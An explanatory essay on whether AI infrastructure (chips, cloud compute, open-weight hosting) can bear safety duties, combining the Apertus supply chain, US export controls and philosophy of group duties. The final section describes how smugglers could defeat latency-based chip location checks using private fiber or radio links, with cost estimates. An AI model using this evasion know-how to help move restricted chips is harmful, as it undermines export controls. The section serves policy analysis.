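# Can chips, cloud compute and open-weight distribution bear AI safety duties?

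## What the infrastructure consists of, and what a safety duty is

AI infrastructure is the equipment and services that developers need to train, distribute and run an AI model. Specialised chips do the arithmetic. Data centers hold thousands of these chips, and cloud companies rent out time on them. The finished model is a file of numbers, called *weights*, which training adjusts to make the model perform well. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others release an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Users usually download the weights from a *host*, a platform that stores and distributes models uploaded by others.

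Governments have started to attach requirements to these layers. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, and researchers have proposed that cloud companies keep records of large training runs. A *safety duty* is a requirement on a person or organization to take steps that lower the chance of serious harm from AI. People who discuss these rules tend to use shorthand that assigns the duty to the infrastructure instead, such as "chips must report their location", "the cloud must check its customers" or "open weights must be safe". Following a single model through the whole chain helps identify who would hold each duty.

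### One model's path from chip to desktop

Apertus 1.5 is a pair of Swiss language models, documented by their makers more fully than most. Their path starts with a chip design. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designed the GH200, a module that joins an ordinary processor to a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computation. Nvidia owns no fabrication plants, so it sends its designs to a foundry, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon with machines from suppliers such as the Dutch firm ASML. Other companies then assemble and test the chips. Even this early in the chain, the law addresses companies. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out due-diligence procedures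 for foundries and for the firms that assemble and test chips.

The GH200s for Apertus are in Alps, a supercomputer run by the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), the largest partition of Alps has 10,752 GH200s, four to a node. CSCS staff can move nodes from one group of users to another by changing labels in the management software and reconfiguring the machines. They did this during the first Apertus training campaign in 2025 so that the Apertus team could meet its release deadline.

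The research team decides what goes into the model. Most of the team works at ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. For *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) started from the weights of the 2025 version and trained the larger of the two new models, which has 70 billion parameters, on 512 nodes with 2,048 chips in total. They also tested each candidate by hand for dangerous uses, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a single risk that was likely and severe enough would block the release.

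The team published the weights on Hugging Face, the best-known host, under a licence that lets anyone change and redistribute them. Before downloading, a user has to accept an acceptable-use policy, and the download page records that acceptance. The file is then on the user's own machine. OnPrem.ai, one of the organisations that tried the model before release, compressed the 70-billion-parameter version to 49 GiB, so a model that took 2,048 chips to train can run on a single GPU with 96 GB of memory. Xu and colleagues accept that anyone with the weights can retrain them to remove the safety behavior. Hugging Face (2026) presents local use as an advantage for governments, which can run a model on domestic hardware and rely less on foreign clouds. Local use also removes a cloud provider that might have carried a safety duty.

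The chain behind Apertus is unusually compact, because CSCS both operates the computer and belongs to the project. Commercial chains often have a different firm at each step. Arcee AI developed the open-weight model Trinity Large, DatologyAI curated the training data, Prime Intellect managed the cluster of 2,048 GPUs and Hugging Face hosts the finished model, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). Most models cannot be traced even this far. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, which covers the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the platform in May 2026, finds that developers seldom disclose the hardware they used.

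### The object, the operator and the network

A small incident at CSCS shows why "infrastructure" is hard to define. To train Apertus 1.5 on images, the team had to download pictures from a very large number of websites, and a few of the addresses were on security blacklists. Xu and colleagues report that the download software kept retrying these addresses until internet service providers blacklisted one of the center's shared outgoing IP addresses. The block could also have affected unrelated scientific projects on Alps that used the same connection. The team paused the downloads and worked with CSCS's network and security staff on a filter that checks every destination against fresh lists of known threats. In its first production run, the filter rejected fewer than 0.01% of downloads. Coles and colleagues report a similar problem with the first Apertus, when web crawling from CSCS looked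 to outside providers like an attack meant to overwhelm their systems. The center then changed its procedures and monitoring.

Whether "the infrastructure" caused the trouble, and whether it fixed it, depends on which of three things the term means. The internet connection is an *object*. It carried whatever traffic it was sent and could not exercise care. CSCS is the *operator*, the organisation that runs the connection and can change how it works. The research team, the service providers, the website owners and the other scientists on Alps make up the *network* of everyone involved. No one runs that network as a whole, but the harm came from a combination of one group's software, another group's blocking policy and a third group's need for a shared address.

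Chips and weights files are objects in this sense. An engineer can build a limit into either, but neither can bear a duty. Chipmakers, cloud companies and hosts are operators. The same organisation can operate one thing and use another, and a person who runs Apertus on a desktop computer operates that copy.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) represents the network as a graph G = (V, E), where V is a set of organisations and E is a set of links between them. A link (u, v) means that u supplies v with something v needs for its work on AI, such as chips, computing time, data or money, so u is upstream of v and v is downstream of u. Partnerships and rivalries run both ways. If the links form a loop (A invests in B, B in C, and C in A), no member is clearly upstream of the others, which is one reason why "supply chain" is a misleading name for this web. Cen and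 colleagues used more than 13,000 public documents to identify links among about 9,700 organisations. Coverage is most thorough around the large model developers where their search started, and private deals are missing, so the true web is larger.

A demand that "AI infrastructure must be secure" could therefore be a specification for an object (the chip should resist tampering), a duty on an operator (the cloud company should guard its customers' weights) or a wish about the network (the failure of one foundry should not stop everyone). Only the duty identifies someone who can be told to act.

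### Duty, responsibility, liability and accountability

People often use four words for what someone owes interchangeably, and a hypothetical case helps distinguish them. In this example, a law requires a cloud company to check who its customers are. The company skips the check on one customer, who rents GPUs, uses them to build an AI hacking tool, and shuts down a hospital's systems.

The company's *duty* was to make the check. That duty existed before anything went wrong, and the company would have broken it even if the customer had turned out to be harmless. *Responsibility* is the loosest of the four words. It can mean a job, as when the compliance manager is responsible for checks, or a share in what happened. Here the attacker plainly has the larger share and the company perhaps a smaller one. *Liability* is exposure to a legal penalty or an order to pay for damage. It can exist without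 a breach of duty, since the law sometimes makes a business pay for harm that it took every reasonable care to avoid. *Accountability* means having to explain one's conduct to others and face consequences for it. The company is accountable if, for example, a regulator can demand its records and fine it. A company can have a duty without being accountable to anyone for it, which is roughly the case when a firm makes a safety promise that no one can enforce.

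*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts responses to harm from AI supply chains into four types. Recourse halts a harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention acts before it occurs. Safety duties belong mainly under prevention and liability mainly under reparation, although a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it.

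Duties also divide into legal and moral ones. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper on companies that rent out computing power, argues that they should have both "legal obligations and ethical responsibilities" in AI development. A company can have one kind of duty without the other. A legal duty begins when an authority enacts it and ends when the authority repeals it. In November 2026 the US government formally dropped an export control on the weights of the most advanced models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. This did not change any moral reasons developers had for guarding those weights. Xu and colleagues say they voluntarily published a document on transparency and copyright for the European Union's code of practice on AI. Even without a legal requirement, they may have had a moral duty to be open about their training data.

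Whether a duty is legal or moral affects who can have it. A legislature can attach legal duties to any body that its law recognises, but a moral duty seems to require a bearer that can understand a reason and act on it.

### What "the cloud must check its customers" means

A *know-your-customer check* establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it will use a service for. Banks have long had to make these checks, and the idea has spread to computing. In January, a US government rule (Federal Register, 2026) set conditions for exporting certain advanced chips to China. One condition is that the "ultimate consignee", the party abroad that finally receives the goods, will use rigorous know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. For chips that others can use remotely, the consignee will typically be a company with a data center.

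So the sentence about the cloud is really about a company. Its employees, or software it buys, ask customers for ownership documents, and its managers decide whom to turn away. If the company does none of this, the condition for the export is not met, even though the chips work the same way.

The shorthand "the cloud" also hides the fact that there are at least two duty-bearers, with different things to do. An exporter supplies the chips, and it is also at risk if it ships them to a careless consignee. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips puts obligations both on the companies that supply the hardware and on those that hold it afterwards, such as data center operators.

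### Export controls are a different kind of duty

Both of these rules are export controls, as are many of the infrastructure duties now in force. Export controls aim to protect national security by keeping capabilities away from particular foreign actors. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the dangers BIS cites to justify the November rule: faster development of weapons of mass destruction, sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and disrupted military balances. The first two would also appear on most lists of AI safety concerns, so the aims of export controls and AI safety overlap.

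The November control depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and the listed places include China and Macau, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It would cover a Chinese hospital group that rented enough computing power to read X-rays, but not a Canadian company that rented the same chips to train a powerful model with no safeguards. The January rule in the Federal Register has conditions that are even further from safety because they protect supply: shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what goes to customers for use in the United States, and production for China may not take foundry capacity away from American buyers.

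Export controls are still the best available evidence on how infrastructure duties work. They show that a government can require a named operator to identify its customers, keep records, and refuse to serve some customers. They can also show where such duties can be evaded. But perfect compliance by every data center in the world would mean only that certain companies had less access to chips. Whether AI had become safer would depend on what everyone else did with their chips, which compliance records don't show.

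### Three places where a duty could sit

The simplest answer is that safety duties at every layer fall on operators. Most operators are companies, universities or public agencies, which are *group agents*, meaning groups with a decision procedure that lets them weigh reasons and act. CSCS is one, and in the blacklisting episode it noticed a problem and changed its practice. An operator has an address and a budget, and it can alter what it runs. The answer is harder to defend where no operator has enough control. Once thousands of people have copied a 49 GiB file, for example, each of them operates only their own copy.

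A bolder answer assigns some duties to groups that have no decision procedure, such as all the chipmakers, cloud companies, hosts and developers taken together, because some harms can't be prevented by any one member alone. A cloud company that turns away a dangerous customer achieves little if a competitor accepts them, but the companies could stop that customer if they all refused. However, such a group doesn't meet or vote and can't be notified as a whole, and philosophers disagree about whether a group that cannot make decisions can have duties.

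The remaining answer allows that some problems have no duty-bearer. *Structural evaluation* judges how a whole system is arranged and what it tends to produce, without assigning fault to any member. One can call a network of suppliers fragile because it depends on a single foundry, or say that it lets dangerous models spread, even if every company in it has done all that anyone could ask. Cen and colleagues give a reason for this approach: when many organisations jointly produce a system, responsibility and liability fragment among them.

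Hopkins and colleagues give a reason to be wary of stopping at the judgment that a structure is unsafe. AI supply chains look as if they grew by themselves, and in their view this appearance has encouraged the assumption that nobody in them is responsible for very much, which suits the most powerful participants. But people built these chains and could build them differently. If that is right, we still have to ask who must change an unsafe structure, and that question leads back to operators or groups of them.

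## Whether a group that cannot decide can have duties

In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of people, such as the passengers in a subway car, could be morally responsible for failing to act together. Philosophers still disagree, and the answer matters for harms that no single operator of AI infrastructure can prevent.

Suppose the customer who used rented GPUs to shut down a hospital is planning a second attack, and the police have published this person's name. Only thirty cloud companies rent out enough chips for the attack. Each can refuse, but the attacker needs only one to accept. Someone who says "the industry" has a duty to cut the attacker off could mean at least three groups. One is a chipmaker, which could stop supplying any data center that serves the attacker. Another is the signatories of an open letter, like the one on open-weight models in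 July 2026. Suppose all thirty cloud companies have signed one saying that nobody should rent chips to known attackers. The widest group is all owners of AI chips, from cloud companies to students with a graphics card.

It is puzzling how a group that cannot decide could have a duty that only the group could carry out, such as keeping an attacker away from every chip on the market. A law requiring all owners of AI chips to register them would not raise this puzzle, because each owner would have a separate duty and could carry it out alone.

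### Why a duty seems to need an agent

According to the *agency principle*, only agents can have moral duties. An agent is something that can weigh reasons and act on them. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), Bill Wringe rejects the principle but sets out two arguments that might support it.

The simpler argument is that nobody has a duty to do the impossible ("ought" implies "can"), and only agents can do things in the relevant sense, so only agents can have duties. Wringe replies that a group that is not an agent may be able to become one. A borrower with no cash still has to repay a loan if they could get the money from a bank. Likewise, the world's chip owners might be able to set up an organisation to act for them, and it would be hard to prove that they couldn't.

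The stronger argument comes from Stephanie Collins, who argues in *Abilities and Obligations* that the function of duties is to guide action. Telling a company that it has a duty to check its customers is making a demand or giving advice. Both leave the decision to the company, so they make sense only if the company can make decisions. Collins draws on the philosopher Peter Strawson's distinction between treating something as a participant in human relationships and treating it as an object to manage. We address demands to adults, companies and states, but not to infants, volcanoes, steel or chips.

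Collins argues that things that cannot decide have no duties, rather than duties they are permanently excused from. Someone excused from a duty still owes something, as when a doctor who misses an appointment because of an emergency owes the patient an apology or a new appointment. A volcano owes nobody anything, which suggests that it never had a duty.

Niels de Haan (2023), in *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers*, appeals to fairness instead. He thinks it is unfair to hold someone to a requirement if it isn't up to them whether they meet it, so a duty-bearer has to understand moral reasons and be able to change its plans in response to them. De Haan imagines a man, John, whose brain contains a device that lets a neuroscientist block any change in his intentions. John plans a boat trip, notices the boat is leaking oil and tries to call off the trip, but the neuroscientist prevents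 him from changing his mind. John knows he shouldn't pollute the lake, but it would be unfair to hold him to that duty because he can't change his plan.

De Haan argues that a group with a shared goal but no decision procedure always lacks this kind of control, even if it counts as an agent in some weaker sense. Its members have committed themselves to the goal but not, like the members of an organised group, to a procedure. This could matter in the case of the open letter. If the police turned out to have named an innocent person, each signatory could withdraw its support, but the signatories would have no agreed way to change the letter's demands.

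### Collins's three kinds of group

In her *Precis of Group Duties*, a summary of her 2019 book, Collins divides all groups into three types. *Group agents*, which she calls collectives, have a rational decision-making procedure that can take moral considerations into account, as a university does. A *coalition*, such as liberals, has no such procedure, but its members each hold a particular goal, know this about one another, and are disposed to work together towards it. A *combination* is any other collection of agents, such as humankind.

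The chipmaker is a group agent. The owners of AI chips are a combination, since most of them share no goal and have never thought about one another. The signatories are a coalition if they are disposed to work together to cut off the attacker, but a signature is weak evidence of that. If most of the companies signed the letter for publicity, they are only a combination.

Collins makes it easy for a group to count as an agent. A group agent can last for minutes or centuries, and it can be a dictatorship or make decisions through discussion. Her *Group Duties: Response to Critics* lists three conditions: each member is committed to abide by the procedure, has some input into it, and can act as the group when carrying out its results. The thirty companies could become a group agent in an afternoon by setting up a conference call and committing themselves to the decisions made on it.

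Megs Gendreau (2020), in a review of *Group Duties*, doubts that members' commitment to a procedure means much if they don't know what it is. Gendreau imagines a leader who sincerely acts for the group but chooses its policies by rolling dice. If members would leave on finding out, it is doubtful that they have taken on duties by staying. Few employees of a chipmaker know how it decides which customers to supply, so the same question arises about which of them share in its duties.

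Collins holds that only group agents can have duties as groups. Her main argument is short:

1. If something can have duties, it can make decisions.
2. Groups that are not agents cannot make decisions.
3. Therefore, groups that are not agents cannot have duties.

In the book, Collins defended the first premise by distinguishing between fulfilling a duty and merely happening to comply with it. To fulfil a duty, one must act for the reasons that make the action right, which requires a decision. Anything that can have duties must be able to fulfil at least one, so it must be able to decide. After critics produced counterexamples, she switched to the argument that duties guide action.

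*Abilities and Obligations* also defends the second premise more fully, by examining cases in which a group without a procedure might seem to decide. Suppose that every owner of AI chips separately decides to refuse the attacker. Collins would deny that the owners decided as a group, because each controlled only their own choice and no rule turned those choices into a group decision. An online debate would not change this, since each owner would still make the final decision about their own chips.

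Conditional promises are a harder case for Collins. If one company says "I will refuse if you will" and another answers "Then I will", the two statements together settle what both companies do. She compares this to a driver who resolves to turn left if the car ahead does. Both drivers' decisions cause the second car to turn, but the drivers haven't decided anything as a group. The comparison is imperfect, because the companies talk to each other and the drivers don't. She also replies that the exchange of promises is a cause of what each company does, and not every cause of an action is a decision.

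### Abilities without obligations

Most philosophers who think that non-agent groups have abilities think that these groups also have obligations, but Collins rejects the obligations. She defines such a group as able to produce an outcome if each member can do their part in a pattern of behavior across the group that would robustly secure it. A mob can storm a building although no member can, because success depends on how their actions fit together. The word "robustly" rules out flukes, such as fifty philosophers at a conference all hitting the bullseye at darts one evening.

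By this test, the world's chip owners are able to keep the attacker away from their chips. Each can refuse access, and if they all did, the attacker would have to steal the chips. They are not able to ensure that every model trained next year is harmless, because each could only try and someone would probably fail. Collins's definition also counts people as able to do something when only their unwillingness stops them, so chip owners could not claim that a worldwide refusal was impossible just because they didn't want one.

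To show why an ability is not enough for an obligation, Collins imagines God or aliens using a giant loudspeaker to order humanity to halt climate change. Each listener would feel that whoever gave the order had overestimated their powers. A student with one graphics card would react the same way if ordered to keep a criminal away from every chip on Earth.

Collins applies this argument only to very large groups that clearly aren't agents, and she leaves open whether an obligation could guide the members of a smaller group. The argument therefore covers the chip owners but not necessarily the thirty signatories. To deny that the signatories have a group duty, she needs the more general argument about decisions.

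### Duties to organise

Collins thinks the members of such groups still have duties. In her view, it is a mistake to say that chip owners as a group have a duty to stop the attacker, but the statement implies that each owner has a *coordination duty*, a duty to act in response to the others with the aim of stopping the attacker. When an owner can work towards that outcome directly, for example by warning other companies about the attacker's new aliases, the duty is a *responsiveness duty*. In other cases the members need to form a group agent, which then has a duty of its own, and their duty to take steps towards forming it is a *collectivisation duty*. According to Gendreau, coordination duties arise only when no other group is better placed to act, so the owners might have none if the police could easily make an arrest.

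The thirty companies don't need an organisation to stop an attacker who always uses the same name, because it is enough for each to refuse separately. But if the attacker hides behind a series of shell companies, someone has to decide how much evidence justifies a refusal and settle disputes with customers who say they are innocent. A joint screening body could do both.

Anne Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, sees a difficulty with requiring people to form a group agent that solves a problem. Each person would have to help create the group and also make sure that it acts. The second task may be impossible, because a new organisation makes its own decisions. A cloud company could help found the screening body, and the other members could then vote to spend the body's budget on lobbying. Schwenkenbecher concludes that the founders can have a duty to set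 up the body with the aim of solving the problem, but only the body can have the duty to solve it, so nobody has that duty until the body exists.

Collins holds that members of a coalition, unlike members of a combination, may presume that the others will do their part. A signatory can therefore turn the attacker away without first checking with the other twenty-nine. If the coalition's shared goal is something else, such as selling more computing time, Collins says each member should assume that the others will keep pursuing that goal, and do the most good it can on that assumption. A cloud company might then tell the police what it knows instead of counting on its rivals to refuse the attacker.

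### Held's passengers and Wringe's addressees

In one of Held's examples, which Schwenkenbecher quotes, bystanders watch one person beat another to death. It is extremely probable that two or more of them could have subdued the assailant without serious injury. Held thinks we would hold the random collection of bystanders responsible for failing to act as a group. She adds that the right action must be "obvious to the reasonable person" (quoted in CounterPunch's *Collective Responsibility and Our Moral Compass*, 2021). The example is powerful because no bystander could have stopped the beating alone, so if the only duties were individual duties to stop it, nobody would have broken one.

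Schwenkenbecher thinks Held is wrong to blame the group, because the individuals who stood by failed to act together and no entity beyond them failed. Held's argument also requires that the right action be obvious, which limits what it can show about AI. Refusing chips to a named criminal is obviously right, but it is not obvious which training runs are too dangerous to allow, so the argument would not show that chip owners were at fault for failing to act together to stop those runs.

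Wringe offers a more systematic defense of duties without an agent. He accepts that a duty must be able to guide someone, but denies that it must guide whoever has the duty. He separates the *subject* of an obligation, which has it, from the *addressee*, whose thinking it is supposed to affect. Young children at a theater have an obligation not to make a lot of noise, but their parents are the addressees. The parents have a different obligation, which is to make sure the children keep the noise down.

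Wringe's main political example is Germany in 1945. One might think that the German people had an obligation to hold members of the Nazi regime legally liable for their crimes. After the Allied victory there was no German state to do this, and individuals could not do it without a legal system. Wringe suggests that individual Germans were the addressees of this obligation, and that they had obligations to organise themselves so that a just state could come into being. He admits that it may often be unclear what each of them should do, but thinks this is common in complex moral situations.

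Schwenkenbecher objects that nobody can have a duty that someone else do something, although parents, for example, can have a duty to teach their children respect. De Haan worries that Wringe's approach would set no clear limit on what can have duties. According to the abstract of de Haan's *In Defense of the Moral Agency Principle*, if things that are not moral agents can have duties, we lose any principled way to say which things cannot.

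AI hardware is a good test of this objection. Although a chip cannot deliberate, its manufacturer can. If a small child can have an obligation whose addressee is a parent, it is not obvious why a chip can't have an obligation to report its location, with the manufacturer as addressee. Wringe could reply that a group acts only through its members and a manufacturer isn't part of the chip, but parents aren't part of their children either. He could better reply, using his point about borrowers and banks, that children and unorganised groups could become agents, whereas a chip could not. If that reply works, "chips must report their location" is still only shorthand, even on a theory that allows the whole human race to have obligations.

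### Trying together and sharing a duty

Sean Aas, in *Distributing Collective Obligation* (2015), keeps the agency principle but counts more groups as agents. For Aas, an agent is anything that can act, and being able to act means being able to succeed by trying. An unstructured group tries to do something when each member acts on a willingness to do their part if the others do theirs. Such a group can have an obligation if each member has an obligation to be ready to do their part, and their readiness makes it likely enough that the group will act.

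The weak point is the idea that a group can try. As Blomberg and Petersson (2020) explain, the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith holds that only a single moral agent can try to do something, while Aas thinks a group tries when each member tries to do their part. Collins replies that if a group's trying is nothing more than its members' trying, we have no reason to think the group itself is also trying. This is a good objection to calling the group an agent, but it doesn't affect what Aas asks of the members.

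In *Joint Oughts and the Agency Principle* (2021), Schwenkenbecher avoids the problem by giving the duty to individuals, who hold it jointly. For example, five strangers come across a car accident. Two of them secure the site, one calls an ambulance, and two pull the driver out and give first aid. None of them could have saved the driver alone, so none had an individual duty to do so, but the five had a *joint duty*. Schwenkenbecher argues that this respects the agency principle, since the duty is held by individual moral agents. People who share a joint duty may also have to coordinate the effort and do what others in the group fail to do.

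People can have a joint duty only if they can act jointly, which requires a common goal and some reason to believe that others will contribute. Five million people who each cut their carbon emissions are acting jointly if they do it as part of a campaign, but not if each does it without thinking of the others. Schwenkenbecher doubts that humanity as a whole could act jointly.

Under a joint duty, a company must contribute until it has reason to believe that the goal has been achieved or that too few others will contribute. This seems to leave a loophole, because three companies could release one another by each announcing that it won't take part. Schwenkenbecher responds that each must first make a reasonable effort to persuade the others. Promising "I will if you will" may not be enough, since everyone could end up waiting for someone else to go first. She adopts Robert Goodin's solution,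 in which each party adds "and I will (if you will if I will)". The extra clause commits a company to act if another has promised to act on the sole condition that the first does, so when all the companies make the same promise, all are committed to act. She also thinks, partly following Iris Marion Young, that the people best able to start a joint effort have the strictest duties to do so.

### Björnsson's criticism and Collins's replies

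Gunnar Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, disputes the link between duties and decisions. He describes a poor woman, Fara, who finds a stranger's wallet and never considers keeping it. She fulfills her duty not to steal, apparently without making a decision. If "decision" is defined broadly enough to cover her case, it also seems to cover strangers on a beach who, one after another, join a human chain to reach a drowning swimmer, even though they have no decision-making procedure.

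Collins replies that a duty-bearer only has to be able to fulfil at least one duty by making a decision, which Fara can do. If Fara deserves praise for leaving the money alone, it is because earlier decisions helped to make her the kind of person who would. The human chain is different because a decision has to fit into a web of beliefs, preferences and intentions, and the chain has none apart from those of its members.

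Björnsson also asks why the strangers on the beach lack the ability to decide as a group, when one person only has to suggest a plan and the others agree. Collins answers that they can acquire a procedure but don't have one yet, and that a duty requires an ability that already exists. Oddly, this means that the thirty cloud companies have no group duty at noon but may have one at one o'clock, because by then they have agreed to settle things by conference call. Björnsson points out that some parliamentary procedures take years, while strangers can organise a rescue quickly. If duties depend on being able to respond to a danger, it is not clear why an existing procedure should matter more than speed.

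Another of his examples concerns duties to refrain from doing something. The passengers on a small ferry are sitting quietly, but the ferry would capsize if many of them moved sideways at once. They seem to have a duty not to capsize it, although nobody needs to coordinate anything. Data centers could be in the same position if they shared a power grid that would fail when they all disconnected at once. Collins concedes that her wording was unfortunate because it suggested that the passengers had to be thinking about the outcome. They can carry out their coordination duties just by sitting still.

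On Björnsson's own account, which does not mention decisions, a group has an obligation to do something if doing it is morally important and if the members' caring as much as morality can demand of them would ensure it in a normal way. Caring about hospitals, in this sense, means noticing threats to them and spending time and money to prevent those threats.

### Responsibility without a broken duty

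The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* distinguishes backward-looking responsibility, which concerns blame for harm, from forward-looking responsibility, which concerns what someone should do to remedy harm and stop it from happening again. De Haan's *On the Relation Between Collective Responsibility and Collective Duties* (2020) argues that a group can be to blame without having broken a duty that it had as a group, because when members break individual or shared duties, the result can be a wrong for which only the group is responsible.

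To adapt the hospital example, suppose that ten cloud companies each skip the check on a small rental, and the attacker combines the ten rentals into one system powerful enough to shut the hospital down. Each company broke its own duty to check its customer. None supplied enough computing power to do the damage, so it would be misleading to say that any one of them enabled the shutdown. On De Haan's view, the ten together can be responsible for the shutdown, even if they never had a group duty to prevent it.

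Collins could accept part of this. She denies that facts about duty and blame correspond exactly, and she thinks some emotional reactions to a non-agent group may be appropriate, though not blame in the strict sense. But nobody could hold the ten companies accountable as a group. An investigator would have to question them one by one about the checks they skipped, and the verdict on the group would come too late to prevent the damage.

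### Where the disagreement changes what people should do

None of these philosophers would deny that the chipmaker can have a duty to stop supplying data centers that serve the attacker. They disagree somewhat about how that duty applies to its employees. Wringe suspects that a group agent's obligations are addressed to both the group and its members. Collins argues that at least one member must have a duty whenever the group agent has one, and that members should use their roles to influence the group's procedure. A sales manager who recognised the attacker's name should therefore raise it with the people who approve orders. The table applies each theory to the other two groups.

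| | Do the thirty signatories have a group duty to stop the attacker? | Do all owners of AI chips have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Collins | No, only individual coordination duties | No, although they are able to do it |
| Held | Yes, if refusing together would very probably work | Doubtful, since success is improbable among so many strangers |
| Wringe | Yes, and each signatory is an addressee | Yes, and each owner is an addressee |
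| Aas | Yes, if their readiness makes success likely | Probably not, for lack of such readiness |
| Schwenkenbecher | They have one jointly, as separate agents | No, because they cannot form a common goal |
| Björnsson | Yes, if proper concern would lead them to succeed | Only if proper concern would be enough even against aliases |

Collins and Wringe disagree more sharply about all chip owners than about any other case in the table, but their disagreement makes little difference to what any owner should do. Both would tell a student with a graphics card to do something useful towards the outcome, which might be as little as supporting efforts to organise, and neither would tell the student to stop the attacker. Björnsson argues along similar lines that if it is correct to say that a group has a duty exactly when its members have the right coordination duties, then the group does have a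 duty in the sense the speaker intended. Collins replies that the speaker intended something false. Collins and Wringe may still disagree about how people should feel afterwards. Wringe (2025), in *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents*, argues that people who could have helped to prevent a harm together can appropriately feel a collective regret, even if no agent existed that could have prevented it, and that this is evidence of a collective obligation.

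The theories conflict over what members owe when others refuse to cooperate. Suppose only a shared screening system would see through the attacker's aliases, the system is useless unless all thirty companies pay for it, and two say they won't. Every company still has a duty not to serve someone it knows to be the attacker, but it is less clear what the other twenty-eight owe towards the system. On Schwenkenbecher's account, they should make a reasonable effort to persuade the two. If that fails, their duty to pay lapses, though they may have to do something less ambitious, such as helping the police. Aas thinks that doubting the others does not release a company from its duty, and that each of the twenty-eight must also stand ready to pay in case the two change their minds. This could mean keeping money and engineers available.

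Collins and Björnsson disagree about whether a willing company should announce its willingness even when the others will not cooperate. Björnsson imagines three people who could save a swimmer only by working together, two of whom would refuse whatever the third did. He thinks the third has no duty to signal a willingness to help. Collins thinks the third does have this duty if signalling is no burden, because the other two would then know that the failure was theirs alone. A cloud company might find it easy to offer publicly to join the system, but the offer could also reveal to the attacker that no system exists yet.

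A law that required each of the thirty companies to join would remove most of this uncertainty. Each company would then have its own legal duty and could not avoid it by pointing to the two that refused.

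## Chips: what the device can enforce and who answers for it

A law that gives each company its own duty does little good unless someone can check whether the companies obey it, which is difficult with AI chips. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but others pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before they reach, say, a data center in Malaysia. A year later, an official in Washington has no easy way to tell whether the chips are still there. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, mapped several routes by which restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

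Engineers could build some of the enforcement into the chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* points out that many ink cartridges already work only in printers from the same region. The cartridge enforces the manufacturer's sales policy but has no duties of its own, so if it stops working in the right region, the customer complains to the manufacturer. Similarly, people would have to build the restriction on an AI chip, repair it when attackers find a flaw, and decide what to do about a chip that fails the check. That decision is the hardest of these jobs to automate.

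### Locating a chip by timing its replies

GPS is an unreliable way to locate a chip because it is easy to fool and satellite signals have trouble getting into data centers. Researchers once steered a yacht off course with fake GPS signals, and others built a device for this kind of attack for about $200. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends locating a chip by timing its replies to messages instead.

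The method uses servers, called *landmarks*, at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip combines this number with its internally stored secret key and sends back a result that only that chip could have produced. The landmark checks the result to confirm the chip's identity and records how long the exchange took.

A signal in fiber-optic cable travels about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the signal takes T milliseconds to travel one way, the chip is at most D = 200 × T kilometers from the landmark. A round trip takes twice as long, so a reply after 20 ms places the chip within 2,000 km. The chip could be much closer, since cables bend and network equipment adds delay, but it could be farther only if the signal traveled faster than light does in fiber.

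IAPS gives an example using real measurements between data centers, with the landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data center in Tokyo takes 4.665 ms one way, which would place a chip there within 933 km of Osaka and therefore outside China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 ms, which would only place a chip there within 4,848 km. That area includes Tokyo as well as much of China, so the check can't determine whether the chip is in China.

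Extra delay can only enlarge the circle in which the chip could be. This helps enforcement, because a smuggler who slows down the replies makes the chip look more suspicious. But a slow reply never proves that a chip is in the wrong country, because internet traffic can take long detours. IAPS cites an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

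Suppose a company registers a chip in Gdansk, Poland, and moves it to Kaliningrad, a Russian city about 100 km away. If officials ask only whether the chip could be in Gdansk, the answer is yes, and the move goes undetected. They should ask whether they can rule out Russia. But then an honest owner in Gdansk needs a nearby landmark and a reply within 1 ms, because a slower reply would not rule out Kaliningrad. IAPS estimates that a few dozen landmarks would be enough to cover the world, with more of them near restricted countries.

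### Ways to cheat

If the officials ask the right question, a smuggler can fool the check only by making the replies arrive sooner. Renting a private line of unused "dark" fiber would avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Such a line would defeat a system that converts delays into distances using typical internet speeds, but not one that assumes the full 200 km per millisecond. Beating that limit would take a radio or laser link, which can approach 300 km per millisecond. Officials could respond by assuming 300, which no signal can exceed, but IAPS's rough trials suggest that more than half of the chips that are where they should be might then not be cleared.

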